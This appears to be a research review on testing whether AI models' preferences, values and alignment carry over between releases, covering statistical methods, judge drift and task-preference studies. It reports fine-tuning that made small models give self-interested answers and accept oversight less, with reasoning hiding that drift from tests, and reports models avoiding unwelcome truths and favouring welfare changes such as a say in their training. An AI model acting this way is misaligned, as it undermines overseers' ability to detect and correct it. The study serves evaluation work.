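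Paraphrases should include opposite wordings. Huang found that Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, had a strong bias towards the word "no", while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest bias towards "yes" of any model in the study. If a test used only the question "Do you approve?", the newer release could look more approving even if the two models judged every dilemma alike.

Kaplan compares the two models' answers to each question when it is worded the same way. This paired analysis is more precise than comparing two overall averages because some questions get an aligned answer from nearly every model and others from few, and pairing removes that variation.

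The uncertainty has to be estimated by resampling whole questions, because answers to six paraphrases of one question are not independent. Kaplan draws 30 questions at random from the 30, allowing repeats, keeps all the paraphrases of each one drawn, and recalculates the difference. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how much the difference depends on which questions were in the test. In some comparisons, the correlation between answers to paraphrases tripled the variance, so 180 answers carried only as much information as 60 independent ones.

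The next step is the null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Kaplan ran it on 40 set-ups, each a model with particular training and settings. On the self-interest questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Without this test, a reader might mistake a 3-point difference between releases for a real change.

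A comparison should also include the smallest change it could detect. Kaplan defines this as the change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The smallest detectable change was around 3 points for a model that gave the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time, and about 6.5 to 11 points for models with more varied answers. For the harmful requests, which had no paraphrases, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. A better AI scorer would help little, because the scorer caused only 2% to 16% of the noise in the self-interest comparisons.

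A result of "no change" should also state how large a change the data can rule out. For instance, Kaplan found that harmful examples in a prompt had no detectable effect on one model's self-interest answers, and could rule out an effect larger than 2.5 points. For some other comparisons, the data could not rule out a change of 5 points, so those null results are weaker evidence that nothing changed.

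Testers should give both releases the same system prompt and reasoning setting. Two models can still reason by different amounts at the same setting. Huang found that, at the "low" setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls and GPT-5.6 Luna used none on 60.5%, so testers should record how much each release reasoned. They should also test both at the same time and through the same service, since Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

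Researchers could adapt this design to rankings by repeatedly resampling the questions, fitting new scores for both releases, and calculating the rank correlation between the releases. They would then do the same for two samples of the old release. If the correlation between releases is clearly lower than the correlation between the old release's samples, and two samples of the new release correlate as strongly as the old release's do, the ranking has probably changed.

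### Known doses of drift

To check that the method detects real changes, Kaplan deliberately produced some in two small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned (further trained) both models on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers, or dose, from none to all. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so differences between doses should reflect the harmful advice rather than the fine-tuning itself.

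The table shows the change in aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points, relative to a model fine-tuned on correct advice only. The last two columns show how often Qwen gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training | Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning on | Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning off | Self-interest: Llama | Harmful advice: Qwen, reasoning on | Harmful advice: Qwen, reasoning off |
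|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist the harmful training until harmful data made up almost all of the training data, and shares of 1%, 5% and 7.5% had no detectable effect. With reasoning off, the same trained models gave steadily worse answers as the share of harmful data rose. The 75% model would have passed a test run only with reasoning on, but anyone who later switched reasoning off to save money would have got very different behaviour.

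Part of this gap is a ceiling effect. With reasoning on, the model trained on correct advice gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time, and differences in percentage points shrink near the top of the scale. Log-odds correct for this. On that scale, the 75% dose lowered alignment by about 0.3 with reasoning on and 1.7 with it off, so reasoning still hid about four-fifths of the drift. The 100% dose lowered it by about 1.7 with reasoning on and 2.2 with it off, so reasoning hid only about a quarter. The finding is therefore strong for the middle doses, but percentage points overstate how much drift reasoning hid at the 100% dose.

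In a separate experiment on the 75% model, allowing at most 256 tokens of reasoning reduced self-interest drift from 21 points to 5, although the limit usually cut the model off before it had finished. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence, drift fell from 23 points with no reasoning to 15, which suggests that having a reasoning phase at all has some effect. This result is less certain, because only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning had an interval that excluded zero.

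In every version Kaplan checked, fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the model did not appear to be reasoning its way to a bad answer and then concealing it. Kaplan suggests two other explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore the effects of the model's original safety training. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation.

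Kaplan compared the answers with readings of the model's internal activations. At the 75% dose, the reading for power-seeking and Qwen's self-interest answers with reasoning off had both moved 71% of the way to their full-dose levels. But training on correct advice alone had already moved that reading about twice as far as the harmful content did, without making the answers less aligned. An internal reading can show that a new release differs from the old one, but judging whether the difference is bad requires comparing it with the change that harmless training causes.

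Missing answers were another source of error. The fine-tuned Qwen models often used up their token limit before answering. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. A later experiment suggested that this had hidden some of the drift, because answers that followed the longest reasoning seemed to have drifted more. Two releases may differ in how often they fail to answer, so a comparison should report those failures separately.

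Other data had similar but less consistent effects. Risky financial advice lowered Llama's aligned self-interest answers by 41 points compared with prudent advice, but Qwen's by only 6 with reasoning on, and that effect disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. The study did not include larger models or any provider's own updates. It shows that a reasoning setting can hide a change in a model, but not how often this happens between commercial releases.

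### When one name covers several behaviours

A comparison also requires knowing which model produced the answers, because a model can change while its product name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered as separate snapshots. When asked whether numbers were prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%.

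Most of the June version's decline in arithmetic accuracy came from a change in how it responded to one instruction. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version's replies averaged four characters, compared with 638 in March. Without that instruction, accuracy fell only from 60% to 51%. The June version called almost all of the numbers composite, and since half of them were prime, always answering "composite" would score 50%. Noise can't explain the decline, because Kaplan reports that Chen and colleagues found the same version's answers were inconsistent only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

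In a more recent case, Kaplan reports that Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The name was an alias, and a provider is free to change the model behind an alias. Anyone who labelled both sets of results "ChatGPT-5" would have recorded opposite findings about what looked like one model.

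A change in a dated snapshot would be more surprising. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, claims to have found such a change in GPT-4o. An agent chose among eleven approaches to a task, such as working step by step or arguing from first principles. GPT-4o compared each result with a baseline answer, and the agent then used the winning approaches more often. Liu measured how much practice on text tasks changed the approaches the agent later settled on for visual tasks. A score of 0 means no effect, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as a strong effect.

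In May 2026, the average over eight runs was 1.18. In June, eight runs with the same snapshot name all gave exactly 0. Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. The difference between the two batches is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show what caused the change, because the runs in each batch went through the same intermediary service at about the same time.

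Liu's later results weaken the explanation. On June 27, runs using the same snapshot name through a different service showed strong effects again, in all ten cases. Liu calls this an official API replication in one passage but says in another that nobody attempted one. The exact zeros are also suspicious. The agent chooses its approaches partly at random, so it would almost never finish with identical weights after two different histories unless the weights had never moved. A fault that kept GPT-4o's verdicts from reaching the agent would produce the same zeros. The episode shows that a result obtained through an intermediary can reverse within weeks, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI changed the snapshot.

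Huang also reports that a model's behaviour changed while its identifier stayed the same. The study also examines what command-line programs add to the requests they send. These additions are another way a model can receive different instructions under the same name.

A change in a hosted model's behavior may not come from a new model. In December 2025 the monitor run by Leshin and colleagues detected a change in a model hosted by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Testers outside the company can't see such a switch. The simplest protection is to retest the old release on the same day as the new one. If the provider has already withdrawn the old release, the old and new results will differ in date as well as in model.

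### When the judge changes

Many tests use a second AI model to score the answers, and that judge can change too. If it becomes stricter between two tests, the later release gets lower scores for equally good answers.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes a way to distinguish a change in a product from a change in the AI judge that continuously monitors it. Before monitoring begins, people label a fixed set of answers, called anchors. The current judge then scores an anchor at regular intervals alongside the product's new answers. The anchors never change, so if their scores move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed.

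Each additional check of the data is another chance of a false alarm. Li illustrates this with the common practice of running an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores every time a new one arrives. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

Li's method works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. The bettor starts with one unit of money. If g_i is the gap between the judge's score and the human label on anchor i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and q is the average gap at the start, a bet that the judge has become stricter changes the money as follows:

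$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i (q - g_i)\bigr)$$

Here λ_i is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the money doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 units is then at most 5%, however often anyone checks it. A second series of bets tests whether the judge has become more lenient, and Li raises the threshold to allow for running several series at once.

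Li tested the method on two real changes. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the monitor identified a judge change in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. A switch to a stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify because it also set off the product alarm. Li's rule therefore waits after a product alarm and attributes the change to the judge if the anchors also set off an alarm. With a wait of 300 items, the rule was correct in 110 of 120 runs. It was correct in all 240 runs on a second dataset of text summaries, where the stricter prompt changed the scores more and the anchors set off the alarm sooner. However, if the judge and the product change together, the rule always attributes the change to the judge.

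Comparing two releases is easier than monitoring a live product, because testers can store all the answers and have one judge score both sets. Kaplan argues that the judge's biases then cancel, but this holds only if they affect both releases equally. A judge that favours long answers will favour the wordier release, even when it scores both sets. Checking an updated judge against anchors has a similar limit, since the judge could score the old anchors as before and still react differently to the style of a new release.

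The judge matters less when it only has to identify a model's choice. Huang had models state their decisions on the dilemmas in their own words, and two judges from different companies read the same replies. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies and disagreed only about whether a model had committed to a decision at all.

### What averages hide

A single number for a whole test can barely change even when individual results change a great deal. Suppose a model ranks 100 options, and in the next release the top option falls to last place while the others keep their order. If that option is a company's product, the drop matters greatly to the company, but Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is still 0.94 and Kendall's is 0.96.

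*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared model releases using 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. The questions have right answers, so the study measured accuracy rather than preference, but the method would work for either. Four small models answered each question ten times. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but while 15.3% of the questions showed what Cacioli calls reliable improvement, 12.7% showed reliable deterioration. Qwen 3 improved in three subjects but got worse in law, so a law firm that upgraded because of the average gain could have ended up with a model that was worse at law.

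Cacioli borrowed the method from clinical psychology, where it serves to judge whether a patient has really improved. It divides the change in an item's score by the error expected in that change:

$$\text{RCI}_i = \frac{p_{i,\text{new}} - p_{i,\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

Each score p is the share of correct answers, and a result above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. Cacioli estimated the error by repeatedly splitting each model's ten answers into two halves and checking how well the halves agreed.

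The method probably finds too many changes, because it uses one average error for all questions. More than half of the questions were always right or always wrong in both models of a pair, which makes the average error small. As a result, a difference of two answers in ten counts as a reliable change. But if a model has an even chance of getting a question right, two sets of ten answers from the same model will differ by at least two about half the time. Larger shifts are much harder to attribute to chance, and the median shift among the Qwen questions that Cacioli counts as changed was nine answers in ten.

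Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 show the same pattern behind a gain of 1.6 points, although the paper gives the number of changed questions as 426 in some places and 591 in others. Cacioli also tested this pair with only one answer per question, at temperature zero. The single answers missed 42% of the changes that the ten-answer method had found, and a quarter of the changes they did show were not reliable by that method. Asking each release about its preferences only once and listing the choices that differ will therefore give a poor list of what has changed.

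Overall safety scores can hide changes in the same way. Before the main study, Kaplan ran a smaller test covering seven kinds of behaviour. After entirely harmful training, Qwen's overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise. But aligned answers fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on acceptance of oversight, although the second result was borderline.

Anyone who tests 100 options separately at the usual 5% level should expect about five to appear changed by chance, and chance is most likely to have contributed to the largest apparent changes. A second test with new questions guards against this. When Kaplan wrote new questions about self-interest and repeated the comparison, the fall was 12 points instead of 18.

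## Do preferences over tasks carry over from one release to the next?

Much of the direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which lets new Claude models choose between tasks and publishes the results in their system cards. From Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the models consistently avoided harmful tasks. Their preferences about difficulty seem to have reversed, from slightly favouring easy tasks to favouring hard ones. But Anthropic replaced its list of tasks during that time, so the new tasks may explain part of the reversal.

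### Anthropic's tests from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 describes the original test. The tasks varied in difficulty, topic, type and expected impact (positive, neutral or negative). Anthropic showed Opus 4 two tasks at a time, told it to complete the one it preferred, and calculated Elo ratings over 75 rounds, with the rating for opting out set at zero. Some options, such as "Do anything you like", let the model choose its own task.

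Opus 4 ranked 87.2% of the harmful tasks below opting out, compared with 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. It preferred free-choice tasks to ordinary instructions and had a weak preference for easier tasks. The topic and type of task had no consistent effect on the model's preferences.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found almost the same profile, but the favourite tasks differed. Four of Opus 4's top five were creative, such as writing a monologue by a time traveller, while four of Sonnet 4.5's involved basic maths, such as calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice. Both models' top five also included writing a guide to building a cheap, portable water filter.

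Sonnet 4.5 also preferred only 70.2% of the harmless tasks to opting out, compared with 90% for Opus 4. Anthropic called this potentially concerning but said it didn't yet understand the result well enough to draw clear conclusions.

Anthropic built a new and much larger test for Mythos Preview, described in the model's *System Card* (2026). An AI model wrote 3,600 tasks, of which 3,170 imitate common uses of Claude. The other 430 cover unusual subjects, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore a topic of its own choosing. Anthropic ran 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, which pairs tasks with similar records. If every task appears once per round, that makes 90,000 comparisons, or about 1.4% of all possible pairs. An AI judge also scored each task on seven properties, including harmlessness, difficulty and agency.

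| | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | not stated | not stated | 3,600 |
| Harmful tasks | strongly avoided | strongly avoided | strongly avoided |
| Difficulty | weak preference for easier | weak preference for easier | preference for harder |
| Autonomy | preferred free-choice tasks | not discussed | preferred tasks with more agency |
| Harmless tasks preferred to opting out | 90% | 70.2% | not reported |
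| Typical favourites | creative writing and design | basic maths | ethical dilemmas, introspection, invented worlds |

The aversion to harm is the best supported of these results because it appeared in both the old test and the new one. The lowest-ranked tasks for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were extreme, such as releasing a lethal virus, while those for Mythos Preview included more ordinary wrongs, such as sabotaging a customer's car or getting someone fired over a grudge. Anthropic also ran the new test on older models, and revenge and harassment schemes were among the bottom 20 tasks for Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

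That agreement is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it seems, because any model that avoids harm will fill its bottom 20 places with harmful tasks if the list contains enough of them. We can't tell from this result whether two releases would treat a borderline request the same way.

### Did the preference for easy tasks really reverse?

The old test sorted tasks into easy, medium and hard. In the new one, the judge scored difficulty from 0, for a lookup with a one-word answer, to 10, for research-level work. A model that likes moderately demanding tasks best will favour the easier tasks on a list that runs from moderate to very hard, and the harder ones on a list full of lookups. Its measured preference for difficulty can therefore change sign even if the model stays the same.

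Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 within weeks of Sonnet 4.5, yet Haiku 4.5's favourite tasks on the new list included debugging and mathematical proofs, which are very different from rolling dice. The two models may have different preferences, but the change of list could also explain the contrast.

Comparisons within the new test are fairer because all the models chose from the same tasks. In this test, Anthropic found that the correlation between a task's difficulty and its rating appeared to rise with a model's capability, and was highest for Mythos Preview. This is reasonable evidence that Mythos Preview favours difficult tasks more than its predecessors did. The evidence that Claude models went from preferring easy tasks to preferring hard ones is much weaker.

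It is also unclear whether difficulty itself drives the preference, because the judge's difficulty scores correlated at 0.83 with complexity and at 0.76 with novelty. Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones, and follow-up experiments support this interpretation. Inventing languages was a new theme among the favourites of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview ranked inventing new kinds of music, mathematics or ecosystems just as highly. When Anthropic reduced the language task to writing a simple vocabulary list, it became much less popular. A new favourite topic can therefore reflect a more general preference, possibly an old one, since Opus 4 had already put designing an imaginary deep-sea creature in its top five.

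The water filter appears again in the Mythos Preview card, in an example where the model chose between it and an art installation about an animal's senses. Both tasks are very similar to ones in Opus 4's top five. The model picked the installation as "genuinely captivating", though it called the filter "more useful". This single choice doesn't prove that preferences changed, since Opus 4 might have made the same one.

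Mythos Preview's preference for agency is also not entirely new, since Opus 4 preferred free-choice tasks a year earlier. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the only model in the new test with a statistically significant positive correlation between a task's rating and its agency. But with 3,600 tasks, a correlation of about 0.03 would be significant if the tasks counted as independent, so a significant correlation could still be very weak. The other models' correlations could also have fallen just short of the threshold, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview differs reliably from them.

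These models also come from different product lines, so differences between lines could look like changes over time. Opus models are larger and more capable than Sonnet models of the same generation, and Haiku models are smaller still. The drop from 90% to 70.2% is between an Opus model and a Sonnet model, because Anthropic's first welfare assessment did not cover Sonnet 4. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than Opus 4.6.

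Later releases allow cleaner comparisons. *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a commentary on the May 2026 model, covers task preferences, so Anthropic was still reporting on them after Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes that model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. If the preference for difficult tasks grows with capability, the newer model in each pair should show it more strongly when both choose from the same list of tasks.

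### How much the wording matters

Anthropic also checked whether rewording the question changed Mythos Preview's ranking of tasks. In one version the model didn't have to do the task it picked, and in another it was told that other agents would complete the leftover tasks. Other versions asked which task seemed most enjoyable or most engaging. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.89, so two releases whose rankings correlate at 0.8 would differ no more than one release does under different wordings. A correlation between releases would be the most direct measure of persistence, but Anthropic doesn't report one. Instead, it compares the releases' favourite and least favourite tasks, and the properties that predict their ratings.

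Asking which task would be most *helpful* produced a ranking that correlated at only 0.48 with the standard one. A forecaster therefore can't use a release's task preferences to infer what it will consider helpful.

A separate experiment used changes that Mythos Preview had suggested in interviews that Anthropic could make for its welfare, such as giving it a say in its training. Anthropic asked several models to state whether they preferred one of these changes or a situation in which Claude was helpful or prevented harm.

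When the alternative was saving a user a few hours, Mythos Preview chose the welfare change 83% of the time, Opus 4.6 80% and Sonnet 4.6 45%. When the alternative was refusing a request that would cause minor harm, such as writing an insulting message, all the models chose the welfare change 8% to 20% of the time. This fits the idea that aversion to harm is more stable than other preferences. The contrast is smaller in log-odds. The models span about 1.1 when the alternative is avoiding minor harm, while Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview differ by 1.8 when it is saving a user time.

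Mythos Preview's high score also has a built-in advantage, since it had suggested the changes itself. And the wording had a large effect. Opus 4.6 chose the welfare change 47% of the time when the question was neutral, 80% when it mentioned Anthropic's welfare team, and 90% when it added that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The order of the models stayed the same in every version. (For Mythos Preview, the card gives both 83% and 91% for the welfare-team wording. The other models' results suggest that 91% belongs to the wording about training.)

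Anthropic also measured patterns in the models' internal activations associated with emotion words, just before each model began its reply. The four models' favourite tasks differed, but in all of them higher-ranked tasks went with patterns of high arousal, such as "surprised" or "ecstatic". The link was about equally strong in each model, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.43. Whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant had no consistent relation to the ranking.

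### Agreement among twenty models

In a study from outside Anthropic, Wang and colleagues tested whether different companies' models prefer the same things, though they didn't follow models over time. They used questions from the website Quora and 180 tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI collection of realistic professional work. Each model made 720 choices between tasks from different sectors, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between each pair of models.

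| Options ranked | Median correlation between two models |
|---|---|
| 10 types of question | 0.79 |
| 200 individual questions | 0.63 |
| 9 occupational sectors | 0.53 |
| 180 individual work tasks | 0.46 |

The 0.79 correlation depends heavily on a few categories. One of the ten, which the researchers call "leisure", consists of 20 artificial questions. The researchers had models write essays on topics of their choice, then had another model invent questions that such essays would answer. Nearly every model ranked this category first, often by hundreds of Elo points. If two models put leisure first and the two unpopular categories, ethical judgements and recommendations, last, and ordered the other seven at random, their rankings would still correlate at about 0.65 on average. So the models clearly agree about the extremes, but 0.79 is weaker evidence that they agree about ordinary questions.

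The correlation for individual questions has a different weakness. Wang and colleagues compared each question with only nine others, one from each of the other categories. The 200 questions therefore formed 20 separate groups of ten, and how questions from different groups rank against each other depends partly on the statistical method.

Models agreed less about which kinds of work they preferred. They tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical services and to avoid real estate, retail and finance, but the preferences of some pairs of models had correlations near zero or slightly negative. Models tended to agree with others of similar capability.

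Agreement between different companies' models is indirect evidence about successive releases. If these models share a preference, it doesn't depend on one company's training recipe, so a company's next model will probably have it too. But models can also agree because they reflect the training methods and data of their time, and their preferences could change together as those change. Preferences also differ between weaker and stronger models, even though models of similar strength agree. Since new releases are usually stronger, this suggests that preferences over work could change as capabilities improve.

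Wang and colleagues found such a relation with capability in another experiment, in which they offered models a choice between a task and a version twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks of the same length, and the gap was larger in more capable models. The correlation between the gap and capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine tested without reasoning, though the second figure could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

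In both this result and Anthropic's finding about difficulty, more capable models had a stronger preference for substantial work over routine work. The tests measure different things, and neither follows one product line over several releases, but together they make a real trend more plausible. A forecaster might therefore expect this preference to be somewhat stronger in the next release than in the last.

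More capable models were also more coherent, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with stated preferences. On the Quora questions, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this trend comes from position bias, which can create cycles by itself. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for work tasks, and the latter could easily be due to chance. If coherence does improve, two recent releases could correlate more closely than two older ones because their preferences are less noisy, even if the underlying preferences changed just as much.

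How similarly the models spent their free time depended on what they could do. Wang and colleagues asked each model for 20 essays on any subject, and an AI judge labelled 84% of the essays "contemplative". When the models had a terminal and web access, their choices differed more. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical images, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A preference that is widespread in one setting may not appear in another.

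### Successive releases in the same study

The twenty models include earlier and later releases from the same product lines, such as Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and 5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash. Wang and colleagues don't discuss these pairs separately, but anything they found in all twenty models, such as the low rank of recommendations and ethical judgements, also holds for both releases in each pair.

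All six models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues had each model label the questions for 15 features and estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. A high score for "uncomfortable truth" lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, so a model would choose an otherwise equal question with a low score about 86% of the time. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids telling users what they don't want to hear. They also warn that a label may stand in for some other feature of the questions, so the data don't fully support that name.

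Aversion to risk also persisted. The researchers had removed harmful questions beforehand, but the models still avoided the remaining questions they labelled as riskier to answer. This supports Anthropic's finding with milder questions and other companies' models.

Position bias was less stable. The table shows how often each model would pick the option shown first if it preferred neither, calculated from the biases Wang and colleagues report.

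| Release | Quora questions | Work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 86% |

On work tasks, Sonnet 4.5 almost always picked the second of two equal options, while Sonnet 4.6 usually picked the first. If the tasks had been listed in a fixed order, many preferences would therefore have falsely appeared to reverse between the two releases. Checking for order bias on the Quora questions wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the two models' biases there were nearly identical.

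### Preferences over a model's own traits

Researchers can also measure stated preferences by asking models which traits they would prefer to have. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) adapted 32 traits from psychological questionnaires about people's self-image. Four models chose which of two traits a future update to them should improve. Each model saw every pair in both orders and under eight versions of the question, for 31,744 answers in total.

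On average, honesty won 84% of its comparisons, and caring towards the people the model works with won 80%. Traits related to self-understanding also ranked high. Self-esteem ranked low, and pride came last, with 10%. The models agreed least about some of the top traits. Honesty's win rate varied by 48 points across the four models, while all four put pride at the bottom. Anthropic's task rankings also show more agreement about the least preferred options than about the favourites.

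Yazan concludes that the ranking is largely robust to changes in the question, because only 26 of 384 comparisons between versions of it showed a statistically significant shift. But each trait had only 31 opponents, so the test could easily miss moderate shifts. The smallest significant shift Yazan quotes is 11 points. Swapping the order of the two traits also changed nearly half of the choices made by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, so even averaging over both orders gives much less information about what these two models prefer.

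Some of the shifts were large. With Sonnet 5, pride's win rate rose from 18% to 37% when the update was for "an AI assistant" instead of the model itself. With Qwen, honesty's win rate rose from 50% to 77% when improving one trait would reduce the other.

The study covers one release from each of four developers: Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B. It therefore provides no direct evidence about whether preferences persist between releases. Yazan has published the code and data, and researchers could ask these models' successors the same questions.

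### The need for outside tests

Wang and colleagues point out that the revealed preferences in system cards cover only the Claude family. There is much less evidence for OpenAI's and Google's models, with one study comparing a few pairs of models rather than a series of releases. Even the Claude results come from Anthropic, which trains the models, chooses the tasks and decides which comparisons to publish. It has been open about awkward results, such as Sonnet 4.5's lower willingness to take on tasks. But outsiders can't tell how much of the change in difficulty preferences came from the new task list unless someone runs old and new models on both lists.

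Training could also affect how well the test measures preferences. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz argues that Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them, and writes that Anthropic is investigating. If it was trained this way, a change in stated preferences might only show that the model had learned a new way of answering such questions. Choices between everyday tasks are probably less affected because they don't look like welfare questions.

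Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare, was brought in by Anthropic and found that Mythos Preview's stated task preferences were largely consistent but only weakly predicted its behaviour among harmless tasks. Eleos worked with two intermediate versions of the model, mostly through interviews, and did not repeat the 3,600-task test.

Repeating the study by Wang and colleagues would be easier. They have published their code, prompts and the models' answers, and testing all twenty models cost about $800, or about $40 per model. At that rate, running the full set of experiments on an old release and its successor would cost about $80, if the old release were still available.

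## Do moral judgements, opinions and personality carry over?

Outside researchers have followed several model families through successive releases, testing moral judgements, political leanings and habits such as flattery. In most of these studies, the level of a trait changed between releases. Many studies report only averages, so it is harder to tell whether the order changed. New releases also often differ in size from the models they replace, so an effect of size can look like a change over time.

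### Moral choices

In an early test, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) adapted the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone. They gave similar dilemmas to 52 models, including several versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The dilemmas vary nine attributes of the groups at risk, such as age and number. For each attribute, they calculated a number whose sign shows the direction of the preference (towards sparing the young, for example) and whose size shows its strength.

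GPT-3.5's preferences shifted from snapshot to snapshot, GPT-4's held steady, and some of Gemini's changed sign. A shift in strength changes only the level of a preference, but a change of sign reverses the order, so the model now spares the group it would have sacrificed before. Not every reversal is important, because a preference close to zero can change sign after a very small shift. Updates did not reliably bring the models closer to people's choices. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is now mainly useful as a warning that one model family's stability is a poor guide to another's.

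Some of the measured change between releases could come from the format of the questions. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg found that models change their moral answers when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". If two releases react differently to such labels, a test that uses only one kind of label may show a change in moral judgement where there is none.

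*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares generations of GPT, Qwen and Llama on the ten basic values that Chetvergov and colleagues also used. In all three families, the values are loosely scattered in early models and more tightly clustered in later ones. The study attributes this to larger-scale pretraining. But its GPT series starts with GPT-2, a 2019 model that only predicts text, and ends with GPT-5, an assistant, so post-training could explain much of the difference. The Qwen comparison is better controlled because both models have about 7 billion weights. Tighter clustering is a change in spread, so it doesn't show whether a new release still ranks the same values highest as the old one did.

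Mazeika and colleagues found that models agreed more with one another as they grew, but Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite. Kirgis used moral foundations theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into groups such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Models differed from one another and from people in the concerns they relied on, and these differences grew with capability.

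The two findings may be compatible, because models can agree that an asteroid strike is worse than getting a kayak while disagreeing about how much loyalty matters. Broad agreement between today's models is therefore weak evidence about how the next one will choose when two good values conflict.

The exchange rates that *Utility Engineering* reports between lives in different countries would be a demanding test of whether preferences persist between releases. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) reports that models rank the world nearly identically in forced choices on the Center for AI Safety's values dashboard. But the exchange rates could change even if the ranking doesn't, since a ratio of ten to one between two countries could fall to two to one in the next release without changing their order.

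### Are newer models less sycophantic?

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six developers on 18 traits, including several forms of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), overconfidence and false balance (treating both sides of a question as equal when the evidence favours one). Each question is a short passage with a blank, which the model fills with one of five options. The options run from one end of the trait to the other and are scored from 1 to 5. On 14 of the traits, one end of the scale is a defined fault, and a lower score means less of it.

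Bosnjakovic then compared older and newer models from the same developer on the traits with complete data.

| Developer | Older and newer model | Type of update | Traits on which the newer model scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | major | 7 of 8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash | major | 8 of 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5 | major | 7 of 8 |
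| xAI | Grok 3 mini, Grok 4 Fast | major | 4 of 6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5.2 | point | 4 of 8 |
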